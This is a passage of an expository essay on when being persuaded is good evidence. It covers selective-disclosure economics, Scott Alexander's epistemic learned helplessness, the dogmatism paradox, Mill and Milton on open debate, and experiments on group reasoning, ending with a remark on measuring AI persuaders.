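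### Running several tests and showing one

Since 2025, two groups of economists have studied senders who can run several experiments and disclose only some of them. In both models, the sender can't fake a result, and the listener doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who runs one public experiment and then an unknown number of private ones. Their example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved and withhold the results. The paper cites DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), who found that only about 41% of 4,209 trials met a legal one-year deadline for reporting results.

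Their introductory example has three possible decisions, which we can describe as doctors' choices about a drug. The company earns nothing if doctors don't prescribe it, 2 if they prescribe it cautiously and 3 if they prescribe it widely. Doctors prescribe cautiously if the probability that the drug is good is at least one third, and widely if it is at least two thirds. Suppose that 20% of such drugs are good, a figure we have added. The company's best public trial passes every good drug and half of the bad ones, so a drug that passes has exactly a one-in-three chance of being good.

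But the company now has a reason to run a decisive trial in private and publish it only if the drug turns out to be good. Doctors know this, so if they think there is an even chance that the company was able to run the private trial, its silence lowers their probability that the drug is good from 33% to 20%, and they stop prescribing. The company would have been better off if it could have promised to stop after the first trial.

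The prosecutor doesn't have this problem. If the test flags the defendant, the judge already convicts, so more evidence can't help the prosecutor. If the test clears the defendant, the defendant is certainly innocent, and no honest test could show otherwise. Dai and colleagues show that the prosecutor can still get a 60% conviction rate in some equilibrium, however many private investigations the judge suspects.

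Suspicion also does no harm if the listener knows how many experiments the sender can run. A sender who can run exactly three can run and publish them all, making them uninformative if necessary, to prove that there is nothing else. If the number has no upper limit, no amount of disclosure can prove this. In one possible equilibrium, the listener is then so sceptical of anything short of proof that the sender reveals the whole truth in the first, public experiment.

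Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, assume that all experiments are private. In their example, half of all products are good, and a customer buys if the probability that a product is good is at least 75%. If the seller could run only one test, and the customer knew which test it was, the seller's best choice would be a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. A product that passed would then have exactly a 75% chance of being good, just enough for the customer to buy.

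Now suppose that the seller can run at least one test, and that after each test there is a 50% chance of being able to run another. The seller repeats the same test as often as possible and shows the customer one pass if there is one. The customer knows how the test works but not how many times the seller ran it. To persuade this customer, the seller has to use a stricter test, which passes only a fifth of bad products. If the seller had run this test only once, a pass would mean an 83% probability that the product is good. The customer allows for the hidden repeats, correctly concludes that the probability is 75%, and buys. If the seller could run ten tests on average, the test would have to be strict enough that a pass on a single run would mean a 95% probability, and the customer would still correctly conclude 75%.

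So the seller still persuades two thirds of customers, the same share as a seller who could commit to one public test. The hidden repeats don't help the seller or hurt the customer, because the customer discounts for them and the seller adjusts the test to match. This result requires that the seller can always run at least one test. If there is any chance that the seller can't, as in Dye's model, some good products will have no pass to show and the seller will persuade fewer customers.

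The two papers' apparent disagreement about how much secrecy hurts the sender comes mostly from different assumptions about how the listener treats unexpected tests. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the listener may distrust even conclusive proof from an unexpected test. Dai and colleagues require the listener to believe such proof. When Arieli and Stewart add that requirement, they get essentially the same condition for a sender who wants the same decision whatever the truth is. That condition always holds if the listener has only two options, such as buying or not buying.

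### From evidence to arguments

A listener can often check an argument by following its steps or looking up its sources. In that respect, arguments resemble the provable facts in these models. But a speaker can't prove that there are no good counterarguments, or that they aren't withholding one. If they mention no objections, the listener can't tell whether they are hiding one or never thought of any, and the silence of Dye's managers is ambiguous in the same way.

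Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious objection to a claim exists, and that a speaker who studied the question would find it 60% of the time if it exists. If the speaker would report the objection on finding it, hearing none should lower the listener's probability that it exists to 29%. If the speaker would never report it, the probability should stay at 50%, because the speaker would be silent whether or not the objection existed. A listener who assumed the worst from this silence would wrongly raise the probability to 100%.

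Unraveling can still work for questions whose answers the speaker must know. Grossman's examples include a doctor's medical school, class rank and current malpractice suits. A patient who asks about malpractice suits and gets no answer has good reason to assume the worst. Asking for the best objection to the doctor's recommended treatment works less well, because the doctor can offer a weak objection and the patient may not know a stronger one exists. Explaining the stronger one may also take too long. Grossman notes that to explain a contribution to ulcer research, a doctor might first have to teach the patient four years of medicine.

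A listener would also like to give an argument less weight to allow for the speaker's hidden attempts, as Arieli and Stewart's customer does. A good argument is weak evidence if the speaker could have found an equally good one for a false claim by trying often enough, just as twelve favourable signs were worthless when the arguer had two hundred to choose from. But the customer knows how often the test passes bad products and has a correct idea of how many tests the seller might have run. A listener seldom knows either of these things about an argument, and may have to rely on a rival speaker to bring up what the first one left out.

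## The case for declining to be moved by arguments

A listener who can't tell how heavily an argument was selected may still be able to find out how often false arguments convince them. Scott Alexander did this more or less by accident while reading books on ancient history, and *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* bases a policy on the result.

### Convinced by everyone

After Velikovsky had persuaded him, Alexander read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so dumb. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals, which won him back, and so on for several more rounds. Reading other fringe authors helped him escape this cycle more than any argument for the mainstream view did. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change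 in the Earth's orbit.

At most one of these theories could be true, so almost every time Alexander had felt convinced, he had been wrong. He could work this out without knowing which theory, if any, was right.

Suppose a reader finds 90% of the false theories in a genre convincing (the figures here are invented). Even if the reader would find every true theory convincing, the likelihood ratio for being convinced is at most 1 divided by 0.9, or 1.11. If the reader gave a theory a 1% chance of being true before opening the book, being convinced by it should raise that to at most about 1.1%. A specialist who finds 90% of true theories and 10% of false ones convincing has a ratio of 9, and should go from 1% to about 8%.

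Alexander puts his own ratio in ancient history at 1, which means true and false theories are equally likely to convince him, so he should keep his prior however good an argument sounds. He says he will nod, agree that the argument makes complete sense, and refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that it is right. That refusal doesn't follow, because someone who keeps a prior of 1% still thinks there is a 1% chance. He also doesn't mention that true and false theories are equally likely to fail to convince him, so he can't count a feeble argument against a theory either.

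### Why most people should not act on arguments they can't answer

Alexander was answering a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning they won't accept an unwelcome conclusion even after someone proves it to them. In the original *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the friend works in business and is talking about job applicants.

Alexander thinks teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea. He could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, and experts could do the same to him. So could a politician, a dishonest businessman or a smooth-talking romantic partner. Someone who acted on every argument they couldn't answer would end up doing whatever the best talker wanted. Refusing to believe anything that sounds weird is a crude defence, but it works even for people who can't judge arguments at all. In the LessWrong discussion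 of *Epistemic learned helplessness*, which Alexander wrote under the pen name Yvain, one reader added that people with a reputation for being persuadable attract unsavoury characters. If so, the arguments they hear will be worse than average.

Alexander thinks that "taking ideas seriously", by which he means following an argument wherever it leads, is a mistake for 99% of people, 99% of the time. He thinks people should learn to do it only after they have learned to tell which ideas are correct. He has never heard a coherent rebuttal of the simulation argument, which concludes that we may well be living in a computer simulation, yet even the smartest people he knows don't live by it.

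His most striking example is terrorists, who according to a study he mentions are disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and often engineers. Alexander suggests that a clever engineer has never been misled by an argument beyond his skill level, so he hasn't learned to distrust convincing arguments, including those for terrorism. This is a guess, and Alexander also mentions another possible explanation, that engineering trains people to see the world in black and white.

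Alexander puts responsible doctors at the other extreme. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies and then, almost immediately, that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. That error rate explains why doctors wait until a finding has survived repeated studies and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and why they rely on institutions to sift the evidence for them. Alexander does much the same when he accepts what professors of archaeology say instead of spending thirty years learning the field. Evidence still influences his beliefs, but only after people who are better at judging it have evaluated it.

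### The dogmatism paradox

Alexander holds on to his opinions about ancient history because he can't judge the arguments against them. Philosophers have also examined the bolder idea that someone may ignore an argument because they already know its conclusion is false.

The philosopher Saul Kripke presented the puzzle in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published it the following year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car. A driver knows that her car is in the car park. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, meaning it supports a false conclusion. She can work this out, so she knows that all such evidence is misleading. But people should disregard evidence they know is misleading. So when her reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like hers being towed away, she can ignore him. By the same reasoning,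 she can ignore a phone call from the towing company and even her own failure to find the car.

Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug spoke, the driver knew where her car was. Once she has heard him, she may no longer know this. If so, she doesn't know that his report is misleading, and she isn't justified in ignoring it. Most epistemologists have accepted this reply and tried to make it more precise.

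Kripke didn't think it was enough. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) emphasises that his puzzle was about a resolution made in advance. While the driver still knows where her car is, why shouldn't she decide not to listen to Doug? Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, asks why she shouldn't take a pill that would stop her changing her mind, or avoid everyone who disagrees with her.

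One answer, called fallibilism, is that almost everything we know has some chance of being false. Suppose the driver is 98% sure of her car's location. Doug has a 1% chance of mistakenly reporting that someone towed the car if it is there, and a 90% chance of reporting a towing if it is gone. If she resolved to ignore him, she would avoid a false alarm about 1 time in 100, but would wrongly believe that the car was there almost 2 times in 100. She does better to listen, even though she is nearly certain that she has nothing to learn. If Doug does report a towing, her confidence should fall to 35%.

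Salow offers a solution that doesn't need these probabilities. Suppose someone is deciding whether to read a book that may contain strong evidence against something they believe. It seems they shouldn't, because reading it could only leave the belief as it was or destroy a true belief. Salow says they should ask which choice would be better if the choice made a difference, which it does only if the book contains strong evidence against the belief. On that supposition, they can no longer take the belief's truth for granted, so they can't conclude that it would be better not to read.

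Other philosophers reject an earlier step. Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, object that Harman's reply still allows the driver to know, until Doug speaks, that anything he could say against her belief would be misleading. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, denies that she ever knew this. In his example, Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the school had cancelled it, she couldn't reasonably dismiss the news. So she knows about the exam, but isn't in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading.

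Even misleading evidence may be worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that intelligence analysts in the Second World War searched German propaganda for clues about shortages, bombing accuracy and rivalries between branches of the military.

A few philosophers accept the dogmatic conclusion. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* compares a known truth to an airline passenger who, as the security guard knows, is carrying nothing dangerous. If only safety matters, the guard loses nothing by letting the passenger through unscreened. But the paper acknowledges that guards don't often know this about passengers they haven't screened.

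### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl also accepts the conclusion and applies it to live controversies such as vaccination, global warming and the existence of God. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarizes the argument of his 2018 book in three steps. First, people can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even after they have spent time with an argument against it, found every step compelling and failed to spot a flaw. Second, they should act on what they know. Third, if they know that an argument is misleading, they have a decisive reason not to let it change their confidence.

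Fantl calls someone open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to become less confident in their own view when they can't find a flaw in the argument. Willingness to keep thinking about it isn't enough. A scholar could spend a lifetime studying Zeno's arguments that nothing moves without finding the mistake or ever suspecting that the conclusion is true. Fantl thinks this scholar is closed-minded towards Zeno's arguments and is right to be.

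Fantl defends the first step, which needs the most defence, by arguing that unsurprising evidence is weak. Gregory Stoutenburg, reviewing the book for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads twice, which is weak evidence of bias because fair coins often do that. On any controversial question, clever people are trying to produce arguments that others can't refute, so encountering one is not very surprising, whichever side is right.

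Failing to find a flaw in a counterargument is least surprising to an amateur, and Fantl concludes, odd as it sounds, that lacking expertise can make it easier to keep knowing something. Suppose an amateur and an expert are both 95% confident of a claim. The amateur has a 90% chance of finding a given statistical argument against it flawless if the claim is true, and a 95% chance if it is false. For the expert, the chances are 10% and 80%. If both find the argument flawless, the amateur's confidence should fall only to 94.7%, while the expert's should fall to 70%.

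This resembles Alexander's reasoning, but Alexander's policy applies to anyone who can't tell good arguments from bad in some field, whether or not their current opinion is right. Fantl's applies only to people who know they are right, and requires them not to lower their confidence at all.

Fantl would also object to Alexander's polite nodding. He thinks that people who have closed their minds to an argument should often decline to discuss it. If they are open about their attitude, they will probably not persuade anyone, and if they pretend to be considering the argument, they are deceiving the other person. He allows that someone with enough charm and sympathy might be both honest and persuasive, but says he has never managed it himself.

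A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Fantl has misidentified what protects an amateur's knowledge from arguments they can't fault. The logician Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are true, and a layperson may find no flaw in his case. The reviewer agrees that the layperson can still know that contradictions are never true, but only because most expert logicians have looked at Priest's argument and aren't convinced. Ignorance alone doesn't protect this knowledge, since an amateur who can't spot the flaws in arguments against a belief probably can't spot them in arguments for it. Fantl answers that people may understand the evidence for their belief much better than the evidence against it. The reviewer replies that such people have no reason to think the evidence they understand is representative.

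The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who agree on some claim until they meet an argument that neither can fault. The expert stops knowing the claim. On Fantl's theory, the novice seems to go on knowing it, even while watching the expert give it up. The reviewer thinks this can't be right. Fantl now says that the expert's failure to find a flaw would be further evidence, which may destroy the novice's knowledge too. That seems right, but it implies that what experts make of an argument can matter more to a novice than the argument itself.

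Fantl admits that the book says little about how people can tell when they know something. He compares his principle to the rule that a gun is safe to fire if it is empty. That rule is true, even though people who wrongly think a gun is empty can kill someone by following it. But people on both sides of a controversy usually think that they know, and the principle doesn't help them work out which side does. Stoutenburg thinks that anyone who grants that people know controversial things will find it hard to avoid Fantl's dogmatism, and that the alternative is to doubt that people have such knowledge.

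### Locking in mistakes

Declining to be moved by arguments preserves false beliefs as well as true ones. Alexander points out that in some social circles the belief that sounds weird is "astrology doesn't work". People who grow up in those circles and reject whatever sounds weird will believe in astrology for life, because the habit that protects them from swindlers also makes them dismiss astronomers' arguments against it.

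The Notre Dame review raises a similar problem for Fantl. He accepts that viewers who heard many historians testify on television that George Washington wasn't the first US president would no longer know that he was. The reviewer replies that, by Fantl's own principle, viewers who hear that the programme is coming up should change the channel while they still know, and calls this "ostrich epistemology". This is the same as Kripke's advance resolution, and the calculation about Doug counts against it. The more reliable the historians are, the more likely it is that viewers who switch off are keeping a false belief.

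Alexander accepts this drawback for society as a whole. He is glad that some people never develop epistemic learned helplessness, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, even though they are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. Everyone else can wait until these people have made the idea well known enough to be worth considering. This division of labour works only if somebody can tell the discoverers from the cranks.

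### Choosing whom to trust

Alexander's discovery that he is gullible about ancient history doesn't show that the professors are right about it. He needs a separate reason to trust them, and he can't get one by judging their arguments, since he has just concluded that he is no good at that.

He also cannot expect the orthodox side to win the arguments he hears. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion believes in plate tectonics without having looked up the evidence, and would probably lose a debate with someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking and has studied the evidence to attack it. Another pointed out that fringe theories with obviously bad arguments soon drop out of view, as the weaker pseudohistory books do. These effects help explain why a crank may sound more convincing than a professor, but they don't show that the professor is right. A third commenter asked why anyone would expect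 popular beliefs to be true, when beliefs can also spread because they are comforting or politically useful.

Past performance is a better guide where it exists. A layperson who can't follow an engineer's calculations can still see that the bridges stay up. Ancient history offers fewer such tests, and some questions have no recognised experts at all. Dentith (2018) argues in *Expertise and conspiracy theories* that conspiracy theories have no recognised experts, and that whatever expertise exists is mostly improvised.

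Experts also form their views by listening to arguments, and they can be wrong together. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law allowing forced sterilisation. A law student who had researched the history commented under Alexander's essay that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. The student couldn't say whether Catholicism, stubbornness or luck had led Butler to the right answer, and thought Butler was wrong about everything else. In 1927, deferring to the experts would have meant accepting forced sterilisation. Refusing to be moved by their arguments would have given the right answer, but it wouldn't have distinguished this bad policy from a good one with equally impressive support.

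Deference also works less well as more people adopt it. If three historians out of a hundred have examined a question and the other ninety-seven trust them, the agreement of all hundred is no stronger as evidence than the agreement of those three. A layperson who defers to a profession relies on enough of its members examining the question themselves.

### Fields one can check

Several critics accept Alexander's conclusion for ancient history but not as a general attitude. One LessWrong commenter called it a restatement of ignorance, arguing that people who know too little about a subject can't evaluate arguments about it but can improve by learning more. The reply was that most people, in most fields, should not trust themselves to tell good ideas from bad. Another commenter thought that people could test their judgment in any field where the answers eventually become known, by predicting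 an answer before looking at it.

Alexander's claim is narrower than some of his phrases suggest. He says he trusts his reasoning in most cases, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. His experience with the fringe historians also suggests a way to identify those fields, even if the reader never learns which theories are true. A reader can pick several theories that can't all be true, read the best case for each, and count how many were convincing. If four out of five were, the reader should give little weight to being convinced by arguments in that field. A reader convinced by only one has passed the test, though that theory could still be false.

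Critics also worry that the attitude spreads from fields where it makes sense to every question that seems hard. Researchers who stop at each step to remember that cleverer people disagree may never follow an idea far enough to learn whether it works. A person who has built a detailed model of a problem can often see for themselves that the model explains part of it, and the critics think this justifies real confidence. One reply is that a researcher can spend months working out what an idea implies while still thinking it is probably wrong.

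Another LessWrong commenter distinguished understanding an argument from being unable to counter it. The commenter can't help believing an argument they understand, but thinks that people who accept whatever they can't refute are open to all kinds of manipulation. The distinction is useful, but people can think they understand an argument when they don't, as Alexander presumably did with Velikovsky's.

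People who can find the flaw in an argument may still have good reason not to look for it. Alexander later attacked a position he called fideism (relying on faith instead of reason) in the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*. In a follow-up there, he quotes a partial defence of that position by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gets emails every day from cranks about P versus NP, a famous problem in his field. Aaronson is as well placed as anyone to judge their arguments, but checking them all would leave him little time for anything else.

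## The case for open argument, and how well persuasiveness tracks quality

Alexander ignores arguments about ancient history because false theories convince him as easily as true ones. Defenders of open argument think most questions aren't like this. If people are even slightly more likely to be convinced of a claim when it is true, then being convinced is evidence for it, and a society that argues freely should slowly get more things right.

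### Milton and Mill

In 1643 the English Parliament banned the printing of books without a licence. The poet John Milton, in *Areopagitica* (1644), urged it to reconsider, asking "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" He thought it was wrong to doubt truth's strength by licensing books. He also pointed out that a printed opinion is easier to refute than a preacher who goes secretly from house to house, because anyone can answer what is in print.

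Milton wrote that prejudice and custom make truth look less plausible at first than many errors, so a censor is especially likely to ban it. He also didn't want to open the debate to everyone. He would not tolerate Catholicism, and he recommended "the fire and the executioner" for harmful books that appeared without the printer's name.

In *On Liberty*, Mill relied more on people's ability to correct their mistakes than on the strength of truth. He thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred can't judge a question that isn't self-evident, and that the eminent men of every past generation held many false opinions. Human opinion is still fairly sensible on the whole, he argued, because experience and discussion gradually correct errors. People may therefore act on an opinion that has survived every opportunity to refute it, though they remain "far enough from certainty still".

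In the book's second chapter, *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, Mill rejects the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought truth's real advantage was that people keep rediscovering it, until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it. Some errors share this advantage. For example, people keep proposing designs for perpetual motion machines.

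Mill expected open argument to benefit calmer bystanders rather than persuade the people arguing. He admitted that free discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently after hearing it from an opponent. But bystanders have to hear each side from people who believe it. A teacher who summarises the opposing case before refuting it won't do it justice, and students who hear only that summary are getting filtered evidence.

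### A weapon that favours the side that is right

Scott Alexander makes a related argument in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He calls violence a symmetric weapon, because a punch lands equally hard whoever is right. Rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric too. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the company paid for. If the better film-maker wins, the side that is right wins only by luck. Reasoned debate is asymmetric, because in good conditions the side that is right can present stronger evidence.

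Even a slight asymmetry can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener who hears both sides agrees with the right one 52% of the time. One listener's verdict is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.08. But if 1,001 such listeners judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Alexander similarly imagines a thousand people taking readings in different parts of a hurricane and averaging them, so that their errors cancel out. This works only if the errors are independent. If the same clever speech misleads everyone in the same way, the majority of a thousand listeners is hardly more reliable than a single listener.

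Alexander has strict requirements for a debate. Two people who disagree must have chosen to talk to each other and stick to one agreed question. Each must accept that the other is about as intelligent as they are and might be right. There should be no audience to impress, and they should be able to look up simple facts. Alexander thinks hardly any political argument meets these requirements, and that even good debate changes minds slowly.

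His own evidence is anecdotal. When he argued against Donald Trump on his blog before the 2016 election, several Trump supporters commented that he had shifted their views a little but hadn't changed their votes. Two readers who leaned towards Hillary Clinton said that pro-Trump comments had nearly convinced them. The arguments moved some unusually open-minded readers, but in both directions.

Alexander's requirements partly explain how he can recommend both debate and epistemic learned helplessness. He imagines debaters who are roughly equal, whereas the fringe historians knew far more about their subject than he did. Hearing both sides didn't help him judge Velikovsky, because an opponent helps only if the listener can tell whose argument is better.

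### Biased speakers, demanding listeners

Psychologists have found that people do badly on simple tests of logic and show confirmation bias, meaning they look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Both findings seem to weaken the case for open argument, but Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that both make sense if human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people.

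Their argument starts from the risk of being misled. People learn a great deal from one another, but if speakers deceived them too often, they would do better to stop listening. Listeners protect themselves by judging how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and by checking what they hear against what they already believe. These defences can also lead them to reject a true but surprising claim from a speaker they don't fully trust. The speaker can overcome this by giving an argument, which shows listeners that rejecting the claim would be inconsistent with premises they accept. They can check this without trusting the speaker.

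On this theory, confirmation bias is useful to speakers, because people who want to convince someone need arguments for their own side. Listeners should be choosier, since they lose by accepting a bad argument. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber described people as "biased and lazy" when they produce reasons, and "much more objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's.

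In some experiments, people asked to defend an opinion usually fail to anticipate objections to it. But when experimenters asked mock jurors for a verdict and then presented a different one, nearly all could find arguments against the alternative.

The evolutionary part of the theory implies at most that listening to arguments benefited people on average in the conditions in which they evolved. That could be true even if arguments fooled them fairly often. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that archaeology can hardly settle the matter, so they rely on experiments.

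### When one correct person convinces the group

The best-known of these experiments use a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

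Only about 10% of people solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, alone. When Moshman and Geil (1998) asked students to discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% of the groups solved it. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle alone, only 41% of five-person groups would include such a person. Some groups must therefore have found an answer that none of their members started with. Mercier and Sperber suggest that members who are each partly right can pool the correct parts.

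Psychologists use "truth wins" for the usual pattern, in which the whole group adopts the answer once one member understands it. But the group might simply be following whoever sounds most confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier examined this possibility in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Each student then read an earlier participant's printed argument, with no sign of how confident that person had been.

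Two larger experiments used a different puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell.

| Experiment | Switched from wrong to right after an argument for the right answer | Switched from right to wrong after an argument for the wrong answer |
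|---|---|---|
| Three short puzzles | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Marriage puzzle | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Marriage puzzle, with arguments drawn at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

Many people changed their minds when shown a good argument, but almost nobody did when shown a bad one. In the first experiment with the marriage question, confidence made little difference. Among people with the wrong answer, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half. Trouche and colleagues also altered the question so that "no way to tell" became correct, and showed people the same arguments. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched, which suggests that people were following the logic and not just the wording.

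The researchers then tested group discussion with 98 students in Neuchâtel, who tried the marriage puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Among the 22 groups in the analysis, 22% of students were right before the discussion and 63% afterwards. Eleven groups had at least one member who started with the right answer, and all eleven adopted it. In five of these, a single student convinced companions who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer. The analysis leaves out one group in which a correct member didn't persuade the others, because that group had a defensible objection (a widower, for example, might count as neither married nor unmarried).

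The students had learned something they could apply to other puzzles. Working alone on two new ones of the same kind, one of which required the opposite answer, 39% got both right. Discussion also seems to matter more than seeing what others think. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, found that when people predicted how well groups would do on the Wason task, even specialists guessed too low.

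### Where truth stops winning

Psychologists call all of these puzzles intellective problems, meaning that someone can demonstrate the right answer using logic, mathematics or another system that everyone accepts. Judgmental problems, such as which of two paintings is better, have no such answer. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that the harder an answer is to demonstrate, the more members have to favour it before the group adopts it. For a typical judgmental problem, about two-thirds of the members have to favour it. Even on an intellective problem, the member who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to explain the answer to the others.

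The strongest experimental evidence that truth wins comes from questions like those in mathematics, where Mill thought open argument mattered least because there is nothing to say for the wrong side. On morals, religion and politics, he thought three-quarters of the arguments for any opinion explain away what seems to favour a different one.

Groups can also fail to adopt a correct member's answer on problems of logic. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), asked Argentine students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. When the arguments were about ordinary facts, students working alone were right 71% of the time and groups 78%. But when only one member had started with the right answer, the group reached it 27% of the time. In a second experiment, which used arguments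 about abortion with the same logical forms, groups with one correct member reached the right answer in 7 of 17 cases.

Massolo and Traversi conclude that truth wins for factual arguments and the majority wins for arguments about abortion. But members who were alone in having the right answer usually lost in both experiments. Some of them had probably guessed, since the only possible answers were yes and no, and so couldn't explain their answer to the others. In the abortion experiment, discussion even made students worse at recognising invalid arguments for conclusions they disagreed with. Students alone recognised 77% of these arguments, but groups recognised only 65%.

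Discussion can also mislead people who already agree. Mercier and Sperber explain that each member of a like-minded group thinks of arguments for the shared view and nobody tries to refute them, so everyone leaves with more reasons for it than they had before. They have heard a one-sided selection of arguments, even if nobody meant to leave anything out.

### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguish two ways a message can persuade. On the central route, people think about the arguments and respond to how good they are. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as how expert or confident the speaker seems, or how long the message is. People take the central route when they are able and motivated to think.

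In a classic experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1979, students heard arguments for making all final-year undergraduates take a comprehensive exam. One strong argument was based on data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam. One weak argument was a graduate student's claim that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduate students did. Students whom the exam would affect directly were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones.

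An experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), which Trouche and colleagues describe, shows how much confidence can sway people even when an answer is easy to check. Pairs of people solved simple mathematical problems together. In the 24 cases where the more confident partner was right, the pair always adopted that partner's answer. In the 12 cases where the more confident partner was wrong, the pair adopted the wrong answer 7 times. Later research found that people who alone have the right answer may not mention it if they are unsure of themselves.

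Confidence was a useful cue in those cases, since the more confident partner was right two-thirds of the time. But speakers can sound confident or write at length without being right, so both cues become less informative when speakers know that listeners rely on them.

### What makes an argument good

Petty and Cacioppo classed arguments as strong because people in an earlier test had found them strong. One commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article therefore calls it "completely circular" to infer from the experiment that people can tell good arguments from bad. If "good" just means "persuasive in a pretest", finding that good arguments persuade people shows only that two groups react alike, which could happen even if both fell for the same fallacies.

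The finding that having a stake in the exam changed how students responded to the arguments isn't circular, because Petty and Cacioppo could have found no difference. But it doesn't show that thinking harder brought the students closer to the truth, since Alexander presumably thought quite hard about Velikovsky's arguments and still found them convincing.

To find out whether persuasiveness tracks quality, researchers need a definition of quality that doesn't depend on persuasion. One option is logical validity, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Few everyday arguments meet this standard, and an argument that does can still have false premises. Researchers can also check whether the conclusion is true, as in the bat-and-ball problem. But good arguments sometimes have false conclusions, as when all the available evidence points to the wrong suspect.

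Under a third definition, an argument's quality is how much it should change the beliefs of someone who reasons correctly. The likelihood ratio measures quality in this way, and a later review by Mercier describes a shift from classical logic towards norms of this kind. This definition can distinguish better and worse versions of an argument that textbooks call a fallacy. A slippery slope argument, for example, opposes a harmless step because it may lead to a disaster. The objection is strong if the step would raise the chance of disaster from 1% to 30%, but weak if the chance would rise only from 1% to 1.1%.

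Mercier and Sperber cite several experiments in which people rejected such arguments when they were poor and found them convincing to the extent that they were well grounded. These experiments are better evidence for open argument than the exam experiment, because their standard for a good argument doesn't depend on what people find persuasive. In a real dispute, though, the two sides often disagree about how likely the slide is, and a listener may be unable to estimate it.

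### When being convinced is good evidence

The experiments suggest that false claims rarely convince a listener who can check each step and has the time and motivation to do so. It also helps if someone present disagrees and can explain why.

But the experiments didn't test what happens when a speaker searches for the most convincing argument for a false claim. The arguments for wrong answers came from ordinary participants who believed them. None of the 35 attempts to talk Paris students out of a right answer succeeded, but that is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

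Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical argument convinces a listener 45% of the time if its conclusion is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The speaker can test several arguments on someone who reacts as the listener would, then present one that works. If the arguments succeed or fail independently, being convinced quickly becomes weaker evidence for the conclusion as the speaker tests more arguments.

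| Arguments the speaker can try | Chance of convincing the listener if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 9 |
| 5 | 95% | 23% | 4.2 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% | 1.01 |

The listener judges each argument equally well in every row, but the fact that the listener is convinced goes from being strong evidence that the claim is true to being almost no evidence. Such searches are one reason to measure directly whether AI persuaders do better with true claims than with false ones.

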